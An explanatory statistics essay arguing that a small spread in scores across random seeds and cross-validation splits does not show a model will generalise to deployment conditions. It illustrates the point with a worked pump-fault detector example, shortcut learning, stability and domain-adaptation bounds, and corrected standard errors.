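# Whether low variance across seeds and data shuffles shows that a model will generalise to deployment conditions

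## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In machine learning, developers build a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Before they rely on a model, they estimate how often it will be right on cases it has not seen. Many repeat this estimate several times with different random choices, then publish the average score with a plus-or-minus figure. This figure, called the spread, is usually a standard deviation and measures how much the score varied between runs. Some authors treat a small spread as evidence that the model will still perform well in deployment, meaning in the hospital, factory or network where people will use it.

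Humayan, Nahid and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *LXNet* about a small neural network that sorts chest X-rays into nine classes. Its accuracy was 0.961 ± 0.007 in five rounds of testing, repeated with three random seeds. They concluded from the small deviations that the network showed "reliable generalization without signs of overfitting" and was suitable for practical deployment. When they tested it on 180 X-rays from other sources, its accuracy was only 0.706. It correctly classified 99 of the 100 images of degenerative infectious disease in their own test set, but only 4 of 20 in the outside set. The outside set is small, but chance would move the accuracy by a few points, and it fell by 25. Humayan and colleagues acknowledge the drop in their abstract, yet their discussion of the repeated runs still reads as a case for deployment.

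The same reasoning appears in other fields. *Deep learning for nanoscience scanning electron microscope image classification* describes standard deviations below 0.4 points over several seeds as "confirming the reliability of the proposed approach". *Nonlinear Imaging Allows to Characterize Granulomas and Fibrosis in Mice Tissue* treats narrow bands around performance curves from four seeds as proof of "valid, robust, and reproducible" patterns. *Transmission Line Fault Type Identification Based on Polar Lights Optimizer-Selected Features* reports an accuracy of 94.83 ± 0.91% on power-line faults under a heading about robustness.

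The argument is that if a model's score barely moves when the random choices change, the score owes little to a lucky choice, so the model must have learned something real about the task and will keep working wherever people deploy it. This is partly sensible. A model whose accuracy swung by ten points from seed to seed would be risky to deploy anywhere, since whoever retrained it might get an unlucky seed. But the inference from stability across random choices inside a dataset to performance in conditions outside it needs checking.

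### A pump-fault detector

Suppose a team wants to detect faults in industrial pumps from their vibration. It cuts its sensor recordings into 1,200 short windows and labels half of them faulty and half healthy. The windows cover 12 operating conditions, with 100 windows from each. An operating condition is a particular combination of speed, load and fluid. All the windows come from one measurement campaign and were labelled using one procedure.

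The model is a neural network, which contains thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them after each small batch of labelled windows to reduce the errors. A network can memorise its training windows, so a good score on those is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case of a model that only repeats labels it has already seen, which gets a perfect score but fails on anything new. The team therefore holds some windows back as a test set and scores the model on those.

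The random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. In training, the seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the data, and which parts of the network are switched off at each step by dropout, a technique that disables parts at random. With the same seed, machine and software, the team can usually reproduce the model. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), the notes for a common neural-network library, identical seeds may still give different results across software releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU.

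A shuffle is a random reordering of the data. Shuffling the training windows changes the order in which the network processes them, while shuffling before the team divides the data changes which windows land in the test set. The phrase "data shuffling" in a paper can refer to either, so a reader needs to know which was done. "Seed" is ambiguous in the same way. Scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* explains that the parameter random_state controls the randomness of a model in one place and the randomness of the data split in another.

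The result of testing on a single held-out part of the data depends on which part was held out. In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides the windows into k equal parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and rotates until every fold has served as the test set. With k = 5, each model trains on 960 windows and is tested on the other 240. Stratification gives every fold the same class proportions, here 120 faulty and 120 healthy windows. It doesn't balance the operating conditions, which are distributed by chance, with roughly 20 windows of each in every fold. Repetition means doing all of this again with new random divisions. The pump team uses the defaults in scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.RepeatedStratifiedKFold*, five folds and ten repeats, which produce 50 models and 50 scores. It keeps the training seed fixed during the repeats, so that only the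 division changes.

The choice of procedure affects the spread even when the records stay the same. Stratification makes the folds more alike, which "can artificially shrink the spread", according to the scikit-learn guide. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example using a constructed dataset of 120 records, 20 of them positive. Scores from twenty random test sets without stratification had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for twenty repeats of stratified 5-fold cross-validation on the same data. Part of the gap arises because each random test set held only 18 records, while each repeat covered all 120.

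The pump team's 50 fold scores average 95.0%, or 228 of 240 windows correct, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging the five folds within each repeat gives ten means, each covering all 1,200 windows, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The team then fixes one division of the data, trains with ten different seeds, and finds a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The team reports "95.0% ± 0.3, hence robust."

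So the team has quoted the smallest of three spreads without naming it, and has used "robust" without saying to what. The scikit-learn developers are specific in their recommended practices, where they want a model to be robust with respect to its random initialisation. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), on machine-fault diagnosis, is a good example for the pump team to follow. Its method section lists five training seeds and a fixed data split, and attributes the reported variance to training alone. In *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, Ocak and Çatak (2026) put the standard deviation in parentheses after the mean instead of using "±", because readers might take the sign for a guaranteed range.

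### Risk under P and under Q

Call the source of the 1,200 windows P, the training distribution. P is a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is a window and Y its correct label. Call the source of the windows that the detector will meet in use Q, the deployment distribution. The risk of a model f is its average loss over everything that a distribution could produce:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

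$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Here L is the loss, which for the pump detector is 1 when the model gets a window wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The risk is therefore the long-run error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Nobody can compute either risk exactly, because that would take infinitely many labelled windows. A team can instead compute the average loss on a finite test set, which estimates the risk under the distribution the test windows came from. A score on held-out data from P, such as the pump team's 95.0%, is an in-distribution score, and a score on data from any other distribution is a shifted score.

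The score also describes a procedure more than a particular model. Developers commonly train a final model on all their data after testing, so the detector that goes into the plant would be a fifty-first model with no test score of its own. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) therefore separates the risk of one trained predictor from the risk of a learning algorithm. The algorithm's risk is averaged over possible training sets and the algorithm's internal random choices, and it is the risk that cross-validation estimates.

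Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. The plant may run a pump at a speed that the team never recorded, or with a thicker fluid. Its technicians may call a bearing faulty at an earlier stage of wear than the team did. The mix of cases may also change, even if each individual case looks the same. For example, half of the team's windows are faulty, but far fewer than half of the pumps in a working plant would have faults.

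Baygin and colleagues show that changing only the proportion of positive cases can greatly alter a classifier's measured performance. Their example classifier catches 68% of positive cases and correctly clears 96% of negative ones. When it is applied to a population with 5% positive cases instead of 50%, the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 94.4% to 47.2%, while its accuracy rises from 82% to 94.6%. Whether a shift does harm can therefore depend on the measure, and accuracy would be the wrong measure for a maintenance crew that has to answer every alarm.

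The word "generalise" covers both risks. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, define a model's expected risk over P, the distribution that supplied the data. Baygin and colleagues define it over Q, the deployment distribution, and add that the held-out records must reasonably represent draws from Q. Both definitions are reasonable, so an author who writes that a model "generalises well" may have measured performance under P, while a reader concerned with deployment takes the claim to be about Q.

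### What the pump team varied

Two evaluations of the same kind of detector can differ in at least seven ways. The pump team varied three of them.

| What can differ | Varied? | In the pump team's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | Ten training seeds |
| Training order | Yes | Ten training seeds |
| Division into folds | Yes | Ten repeats |
| Sample of records | No | The same 1,200 windows throughout |
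| Operating condition | No | The same 12 conditions in training and test parts |
| Labelling practice | No | One procedure |
| Date | No | One measurement campaign |

Two of the entries marked "No" could be contested. The records varied only in that each model trained on a different 960 of the same 1,200 windows, and the team never collected more from the pumps. Each test fold contained windows from many operating conditions, but none of those conditions was new to the model because the other folds also contained windows from them. A group is a set of records that share a source, such as an operating condition, a patient or a hospital.

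Bouthillier and colleagues give a longer list of sources of variation: data sampling, random alteration of the training examples, starting weights, dropout, data order, and the search for hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, lists much the same items as algorithmic factors. The pump team chose its hyperparameters once and did not vary them. Bouthillier and colleagues assume throughout that all records are independent draws from one distribution. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms on a benchmark, but it leaves operating condition, labelling practice and date out of their scheme, however many sources of variation an experimenter randomises.

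Test scores for real pumps can vary widely between operating conditions. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025) describes a 5-fold test in which the folds held different kinds of flow. AUC-ROC, the chance that a model ranks a random faulty recording above a random healthy one, differed by up to 0.6 between folds. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Models did best on the fold whose healthy recordings came from abrupt valve closures and much worse on the one with constant flow. The researchers could not establish why, and they mainly reported the best fold for each configuration. If they had mixed the flow types evenly across the folds, as the pump team's random division does, much of that difference might not have appeared in the spread.

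### Three questions about one number

"95.0% ± 0.3, hence robust" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

1. Is the number reproducible? If a colleague took the same 1,200 windows and the same code, and changed only the seeds and the divisions, would the result again be close to 95%?
2. Is it accurate for P? If the team returned to the same 12 conditions and recorded fresh windows in the same way, would the detector get about 95% of those right?
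3. Does it carry over to Q? Would the detector do as well on a thirteenth condition, with another technician's labels, or next year?

Baygin and colleagues explain why low variance should be distinguished from generalisation: "A validation estimate can be stable and still target the wrong task." Published audits have found large performance drops in models with low variance, including the network-intrusion detectors in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026).

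Justice and colleagues (1999) drew a similar distinction in medicine. *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information* splits generalisability into reproducibility and transportability. A prognostic system is reproducible if it stays accurate for new patients from the same population, which for the pump detector means fresh windows from P. Transportability concerns patients from a different population, which corresponds to Q. The term "reproducible" can mislead here, because machine-learning engineers usually use it to mean only that the same data and code give the same number again.

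## Why a small spread leaves other conditions untested

The pump team cannot learn whether its 95.0% carries over to Q by running more seeds or more repeats. Each score in its report depends on the 1,200 windows, which came from P, and on a training procedure with its random choices. The plant where the detector will work had no influence on any of these. If the company picked a different plant the day after the team finished, every number in the report would stay the same, including the spread. In symbols:

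$$\Pr(\text{report} \mid P, Q) = \Pr(\text{report} \mid P)$$

The same report is therefore compatible with any result on Q. At 95% accuracy, the detector gets 60 of the 1,200 windows wrong in each repeat. Suppose all 60 come from one operating condition, so the detector gets 40 of 100 windows right there and every window right in the other eleven. Accuracy would then be about 40% at a plant that runs its pumps only in that condition, and nearly 100% at a plant that never uses it. Both plants stay within the twelve conditions that the team recorded. In a thirteenth, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D’Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes testing on held-out data as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. That guarantee does not cover accuracy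 in a single condition or on data from outside the training distribution.

A small spread across seeds is no evidence of how P and Q are related. Engineers do choose plants that resemble the test rig, and a model that holds up across seeds may tend to hold up elsewhere, but support for that has to come from other evidence, such as past cases in which people measured the same models on both kinds of data.

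### A detector that learns a shortcut

A simpler detector shows how every seed can be wrong together. Suppose each window has two yes-or-no features. One is a vibration at the frequency where a damaged bearing knocks, which gives the right answer for 90% of windows on both P and Q. The other is a faint electrical hum. The team recorded most of its faulty pumps with a data logger that hums, so the hum gives the right answer for 98% of windows on P. The plant uses its loggers on healthy and faulty pumps alike, so the hum is right for only 50% of windows on Q. On both P and Q, half of the windows are faulty, each feature is equally reliable on faulty and healthy windows, and the two features' errors are independent.

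Training searches for the rule that makes the fewest errors on P. The choice between the features matters only on the 11.6% of windows where they disagree. The hum is right and the bearing signal wrong on 9.8% of all windows (0.98 × 0.10), while the reverse is true of 1.8% (0.90 × 0.02). The hum is therefore right in 84% of the disagreements. The best rule on P is to follow the hum every time, and using the bearing signal as well does not reduce errors.

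With enough data, a network should learn this rule whatever its starting weights. If ten seeds all learn it and the team scores them on the same test windows, their scores will be identical, near 98% in distribution (P) and near 50% under the shift (Q), with a standard deviation of zero on both. Drawing 1,200 fresh test windows for each seed would add sampling noise of about 0.4 points on P and 1.4 points on Q, far less than the 48-point drop. A model that ignored the hum would score 90% on both, but the team would probably discard it because it scores eight points lower on every test they can run.

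*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) includes a similar example, an image task called Colored MNIST. The model has to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from digits from 5 to 9, and every digit is red or green. *Fishr* (2021), which uses the same task, describes the set-up. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one training set and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test set. Over ten runs, ordinary training reached 87.4 ± 0.2% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 ± 0.6% in the test environment. This test is harsher than the pump example because it reverses the shortcut instead of making it useless, but the spread was small in both environments even though accuracy fell by 70 points.

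D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural. They call a failure underspecified when models that differ only in seed score alike on P but differently on Q. Real cases can involve both. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the scores of small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity fell under distribution shift in a consistent pattern across seeds, but they also varied more between seeds as the shift grew.

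### What a fixed condition adds to the spread

Researchers in educational testing have a standard way to describe this problem, known as generalizability theory. They write a score as an overall average plus a separate effect for each thing that can vary. If the effects are independent, their variances add up. For the pump detector:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{split}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sample}} + \sigma^2_{\text{condition}}$$

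This is the variance between scores that differ in all four respects. A team that changes only the seed and the split observes only the first two terms. The sample and the conditions stay fixed, so they add the same constant to every score. However large that constant is, it shifts the mean without changing the spread.

The pump team's standard deviations, 0.6 points between seeds and 0.3 between repeats, combine to 0.67 points (the square root of 0.36 + 0.09). Without the sample term, scores that also differ in operating condition would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points if the standard deviation between conditions were 1 point, and about 15 points if it were 15. The team would observe 0.67 points in either case.

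More runs make the report look more precise without helping. For an average over K seeds and R repeats, the variance is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{split}}}{R} + \sigma^2_{\text{sample}} + \sigma^2_{\text{condition}}$$

Training with a thousand seeds would almost eliminate the uncertainty due to the seed, but it would not reduce the uncertainty due to the data sample or the conditions, because the team would still have only one of each.

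Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". In one example, several raters mark every candidate's answer to a single essay question. The raters may agree closely, but some candidates would have done much better on a different question, and this can't be seen in the data. Some testing organisations repeat the analysis for many exams, each with its own single question, and point to the consistently high correlations. Brennan explains that this only repeats the confounding. Even a smaller second study can help to separate the effects if the same candidates answer at least two questions.

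Evaluators of language models have the same problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had one model grade short science answers under one prompt. The model got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, yet a standard consistency coefficient was almost the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free ones (0.5231). Asking for the same verdict repeatedly would not have helped either, because it measures only the randomness in the model's output. An evaluator has to use more than one wording of the prompt to find out whether the verdicts depend on it.

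When researchers vary the conditions, a source of variance that was previously held fixed can turn out to be the largest. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five language models on four safety benchmarks, under four kinds of scaffold, the software that surrounds a model. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 58.8% of the random variance, so a model's relative standing depended heavily on the benchmark. The coefficient for how well the models' relative standing would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks was 0.251, but five models are too few for a precise estimate, and the interval ran from 0 to 0.879.

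The formula for the pump detector leaves out interactions of this kind. Underspecified failure is an interaction between seed and condition, in which models trained with different seeds perform alike in one condition and differently in another. A team that tests in one condition can't separate this from the plain seed effect. A small spread on P doesn't show that the spread is small elsewhere, because training optimises every model's performance on P but not in other conditions. Even on familiar data, seeds can vary far more on one property than on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for certified robustness, which concerns whether small changes to an input provably leave the answer unchanged. An earlier study of a different network found a standard deviation of 0.1% over fifty seeds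 for ordinary image-classification accuracy.

The factors that belong in the sum depend on what will vary in use. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, keeps the seed fixed at 42 and leaves out the cross-validation fold because folds are used in research but not in operational scoring. The pump team varied its folds, which the plant will never encounter, while keeping operating conditions the same even though the plant may well change them.

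### What stability theory guarantees

There is a body of theory in which stability does imply generalisation, and it offers the best defence of the pump team's reasoning. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, asked how much a trained model changes when someone removes a single training record. Let S be a training set of m records, let A_S be the model that algorithm A produces from it, and write L(f, z) for the loss of model f on a case z. The algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every record i and every case z,

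$$\left|L(A_S, z) - L(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)\right| \le \beta$$

where the second model comes from the same training set without record i. Replacing a record instead of removing it changes the loss by at most 2β. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

$$R_P(A_S) \le \hat{R}(A_S) + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

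Here R̂ is the average loss on the training records. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the intuition that a stable algorithm can't make much use of the quirks of any one training example, so its training loss is less likely to be too optimistic. For 1,200 records, a loss between 0 and 1, β = 1/1,200 and δ = 0.05, the bound puts the risk on P at most about 18 points above the training error. Even if β were zero, the margin would still be 3.5 points, because 1,200 records are a finite sample.

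The bound is useful only if the loss changes gradually. The pump team's loss is either 0 or 1, so β must also be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same function. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by using a smoother loss for classifiers.

Changing a training record is also different from changing a seed. The 2002 theorem covers deterministic algorithms that ignore the order of their data, so it doesn't address variation across seeds or shuffles. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training record has no seed, so its spread across seeds is zero, but removing one record can flip its answer for every nearby case.

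Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, extended the theory to algorithms with seeds. They hold the random choices fixed while removing a record, and add a term for the most that the loss can change when the algorithm redraws one of those choices. Low sensitivity to the seed tightens this bound. But the added term is a worst case over all training sets and test cases, which ten seeds can't establish, and the bound still depends on β. Elisseeff and colleagues also warn that the bounds are unusable in practice with only several hundred or several thousand records, which would rule out applying them to the pump team's 1,200.

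The team could try to measure stability directly by retraining on slightly different data. Luo and Barber (2024) show in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* that such tests have little power without knowledge of the algorithm or the data. They call an algorithm stable if removing one training record, at the same seed, changes a prediction by more than a set amount in no more than a chosen share of cases. Suppose that share is 5%, and the test may wrongly certify an unstable algorithm no more than 5% of the time. With 1,200 windows of real-valued readings and training sets of 960, their bound implies that the test would certify even a perfectly stable algorithm at most about 5.3% of the time.

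Even if someone proved the detector's algorithm stable, the guarantee would still apply to P. Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof requires the training records and the test case to come from the same distribution. One step swaps a training record with a fresh case and relies on the average staying the same, which holds because both come from that distribution. If the fresh case came from Q, the swap would put a plant window into the training set and the step would fail. The tighter inequality in *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* (2019) also compares training cases with independent copies from the same distribution.

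The hum detector is consistent with the theorem. If the algorithm learns to follow the hum whichever record the team removes, then β = 0, yet the detector's risk is 2% on P and 50% on Q. The definition of uniform stability covers every possible case, including windows from the plant, so the detector's answers there are also stable even though half of them are wrong.

### What a guarantee for Q would need

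Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out a bound for a model that people train in one place and use in another. Let H be the set of models that training could choose from. For every model h in H,

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The distance d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of R_P and R_Q that any single model in H achieves. If λ is large, no model in H does well on both P and Q, and training on P alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on Q. A version of the bound for finite data adds a sampling term.

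For the simplified detector, let H contain only the hum rule and the bearing rule. They disagree on 11.6% of windows on P and 50% on Q, so half the distance between P and Q is 0.50 − 0.116 = 0.384. The bearing rule is wrong 10% of the time on both P and Q, so λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The bound for the hum rule is then 0.02 + 0.384 + 0.20 = 0.604, and its actual risk on Q is 0.50. The bound for the bearing rule is higher, at 0.684, although its actual risk is 0.10. The bound is therefore a poor way to choose between models, and a large value doesn't show that a model will fail, but it does show that a guarantee would have to account for λ and the distance between P and Q as well as the risk on P.

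Seed spread doesn't help estimate either of the added terms. The distance depends on P, Q and the set of models, and λ also depends on the correct labels in both places. If the plant's loggers hummed in the same pattern as the team's, the distance would fall to zero and λ to 0.04, but the seed spread on P would not change. The team could help estimate the distance by running its ten models on windows from the plant and counting how often they disagree, but the new information would come from the plant's windows.

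### When deployment cases are exchangeable

The team's result would carry over to the plant if the deployment cases were exchangeable with the development records, meaning that shuffling the two together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Nothing in the data would then distinguish a plant window from a held-out one, so the 95.0% would estimate accuracy in the plant. The spread would still give only part of the uncertainty in that estimate, because it leaves out the sample term.

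An evaluator can start checking this before collecting any data by going through the factors that might differ. *Measured or Real?* (2026) treats the levels of a factor as exchangeable when any one could stand in for another, and requires deciding whether they are before the analysis. Seeds are exchangeable, but water can't stand in for a thick fluid if the maintenance crew wants to know how the detector performs with the thick fluid. The paper advises keeping levels separate when in doubt, because separating levels that turn out to agree only loses some statistical power, whereas pooling levels that differ can hide a real difference. In its comparisons of language models, there were 16 cases where the ranking reversed depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt, and pooling the results across those numbers produced a single winner in 15 of them.

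The next check needs windows from the plant but no labels for them. Ben-David and colleagues show that a classifier can measure how far apart two sets of inputs are. The evaluator marks the development windows 0 and an equal number of plant windows 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on held-out windows. If its error rate is e, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors.

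In the hum example, comparing the features one at a time would show no difference between the two places, because each feature is present in half of the windows in both. A classifier that uses both features can label a window "plant" whenever exactly one of them is present, and it will be right for 69% of all windows. Its error rate of 0.308 gives a distance of 0.768, and half of that is the 0.384 in the bound.

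This check can mislead in both directions. The classifier may separate the windows by something harmless, such as a sensor's background noise that the pump detector ignores. It may also miss a real difference because it is too weak or has too few windows. Even if the inputs match, the plant's technicians may label them differently from the team. The two groups could test this by labelling the same hundred windows and comparing their answers. The evaluator can only detect changes over time by repeating the checks after deployment.

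## Running repeated stratified cross-validation and computing its uncertainty

Repeated cross-validation can supply an interval for the 95.0% that allows for the sample term, provided that the team corrects the usual standard error.

### Choosing k and dividing the data

The number of folds, k, decides how much data each model trains on. The pump networks train on 600 windows if k = 2, 960 if k = 5 and 1,080 if k = 10, while the final detector will train on all 1,200. Networks usually improve with more data, so a small k makes the score slightly understate the final detector's performance. This bias matters most for large datasets, where the interval is narrow. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) tested one method that trains each model on half of the data. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the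 method's 95% intervals contained the true error about 90% of the time on small datasets and much less often on large ones.

A large k takes more computing and is reputed to give noisy estimates. Baygin and colleagues warn that leave-one-out validation, where every record is its own fold, can have high variance. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) dispute this in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. They derive an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validation score and find that, to a first approximation, the variance doesn't depend on k, because each record is tested once and helps to train all the other models whatever k is. Leave-one-out then has the smallest variance of any k, provided that larger training sets don't make the estimate more variable. They regard this condition as normal for a learning algorithm. In their simulation with 250 records and a simple smoothing model, the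 variance fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. Their theory assumes independent records and holds the seeds fixed or averages over them.

Leave-one-out would mean training 1,200 networks, so the pump team is left with five folds or ten. Either is reasonable, but five may be better if the team reports AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC compares faulty windows with healthy ones, and ordinary k-fold cross-validation only compares windows in the same fold. Five folds therefore cover 72,000 of the 360,000 possible pairs, while ten cover 36,000. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, five folds gave a less variable AUC than ten at every sample size.

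The team should use only the training part of each split for anything it fits or chooses using data, including hyperparameters. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of breaking this rule on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the inputs with statistics from the whole dataset, and similar shortcuts, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Picking the best of several model configurations by their test scores raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average, with an increase in 92% of datasets. If the pump team chose its hyperparameters using these same folds, its 95.0% is probably too high, and more repeats would not reveal the problem.

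### What stratification removes

Without stratification, the number of faulty windows in a fold would vary around 120, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector is better at one class than the other, this variation adds noise to the score, which stratification removes without any extra training.

How much stratification helps depends on the model. Eve and colleagues compared stratified and unstratified splits on a set of tissue images with balanced classes. Stratifying made almost no difference for three convolutional networks. A fourth network had barely learned the task and often gave nearly the same answer for every image, so its score followed the class proportions of the test set. For this network, stratifying halved the variance of the accuracy from a single split and reduced the variance of two probability-based measures by a factor of 35 to 48.

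Stratification therefore reduces the variation in scores most for a useless model. A pump detector that labels every window "faulty" gets exactly 120 of 240 right in every stratified fold, so its accuracy is 50.0% with a standard deviation of zero. In random folds the standard deviation would be about 3 percentage points.

Stratification also hides how the detector would respond to a different fault rate. If it recognises a share *a* of faulty windows and a share *b* of healthy ones, and a share π of all windows are faulty, then

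$$\text{accuracy} = \pi a + (1-\pi)\,b$$

Suppose one detector recognises 93% of faulty windows and 97% of healthy ones, and another recognises 97% of faulty windows and 93% of healthy ones. Both average 95.0% in stratified folds. At a plant where 2% of windows are faulty, and each class looks the same as in the team's data, the first would be 96.9% accurate and the second 93.1%. About 39% of the first detector's alarms would be genuine, compared with 22% of the second's. Every stratified fold has a fault rate of 50%, so the spread across folds can't show how either detector would perform at 2%. Random folds would hardly help, since their fault rates would also stay close to 50%. The team should report *a* and *b* separately and put the plant's expected fault rate into the formula.

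### Why fifty scores are not fifty measurements

The usual standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. For the team's 50 fold scores, that is

$$\frac{1.4}{\sqrt{50}} = 0.20 \text{ points}$$

That gives a 95% interval of about ± 0.4 points, which would be correct for 50 independent scores, but the team tested the same 1,200 windows ten times. It could expect a standard error of 0.20 points from 12,000 different windows, but its 50 test sets reach that total only by counting each window ten times. If one window has the wrong label, a good detector will be marked wrong on it in all ten repeats.

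The scores also depend on each other because the models' training sets overlap. Within one repeat, any two models share 720 of their 960 training windows, and each model's training set includes the other's entire test fold. Two test folds from different repeats share 48 windows on average.

Let K be the total number of splits, here 50. Let s² be the variance of the score from one split, and c the average covariance between the scores from two splits. Both describe how scores would vary if the team recorded a fresh set of windows each time as well as dividing them afresh. The variance of the average adds up K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, then divides by K²:

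$$\text{Var} = \frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,c$$

Repetition shrinks s²/K towards zero but does not reduce c, which is positive because an easy set of windows raises all the scores together. As the number of splits grows, the variance therefore approaches c.

For repeated k-fold cross-validation, O'Connell and Speiser give an exact version. With R repeats,

$$\text{Var} = V_{\text{sample}} + \frac{V_{\text{split}}}{R}$$

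The sampling variance, V_sample, is the variance that would remain after unlimited repetition. The split noise, V_split, is the variance between repeats on the same data. The pump team's 0.3 points estimates the square root of V_split, and for the average of ten repeats it shrinks to 0.3/√10, or about 0.09 points. This is a fair measure of reproducibility, but it doesn't measure V_sample, which is usually much larger. O'Connell and Speiser checked their theory by measuring the variance over 100,000 simulated datasets, and their predictions for the total variance were within about 6% of the measured values in all 51 comparisons.

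### Correcting the standard error

The difficulty is that the team has only one dataset, so it can't observe how the score varies from one dataset to another. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of the k-fold variance is unbiased for every distribution, a result that O'Connell and Speiser set out in their review of earlier work. For one pass through n records in folds of m, the variance depends on three quantities:

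$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

Here σ² is the variance of the loss on one record, ω is the covariance between losses in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between losses in different folds. For the pump team, γ has a weight of 0.8 and σ² has a weight of less than 0.001, so even a tiny γ matters.

The team can't separate γ from the average loss μ. The product of the losses on two windows has expected value γ + μ² if the windows come from different folds and ω + μ² if they come from the same fold. The square of a single loss has expected value σ² + μ². The three weights in the formula add up to 1, so combining these products with those weights always leaves one μ² in the estimate, and the team has no separate estimate of μ² to subtract. If 5% of the answers are wrong, for example, the team can't tell from the losses whether the procedure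 normally makes 5% errors, or normally makes 4% and did worse on this dataset.

Any usable interval therefore has to assume something. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) assumed that the correlation between the scores from two splits equals the share of records in the test set, which is 0.2 for the pump team. The standard deviation that the team observes, call it ŝ, understates s because anything that moves all the scores together adds nothing to the spread. In fact ŝ² estimates s² − c. Putting c = 0.2s² into the variance formula and rewriting it in terms of ŝ gives the corrected standard error:

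$$\text{SE} = \hat{s}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

For the pump detector:

$$1.4\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{240}{960}} = 0.73 \text{ points}$$

With the usual multiplier for 50 scores, 2.01, the 95% interval is about ± 1.5 points, from 93.5% to 96.5%. The uncorrected interval ran from 94.6% to 95.4%. If the team increased to 100 repeats, for a total of 500 networks, the uncorrected standard error would fall to 0.06 points, but the corrected one would fall only to 0.70.

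Nadeau and Bengio devised the correction for test sets drawn independently at random, so using it for repeated k-fold cross-validation is an extension. Folds that cover every window exactly once produce less split noise than independent test sets, which makes the 1/50 term slightly too large, but removing it would only reduce the standard error to 0.70. The correlation that the correction assumes matters more. O'Connell and Speiser show that this correlation is right, to a first approximation, when the model trains by minimising the same loss that the team reports. Otherwise the corrected interval can be too wide or too narrow. This applies to the pump network, which trains on a smooth loss while the team reports accuracy.

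Both intervals are also valid only if the 1,200 windows are independent. Windows from the same operating condition probably resemble each other, in which case the true uncertainty is larger than ± 1.5.

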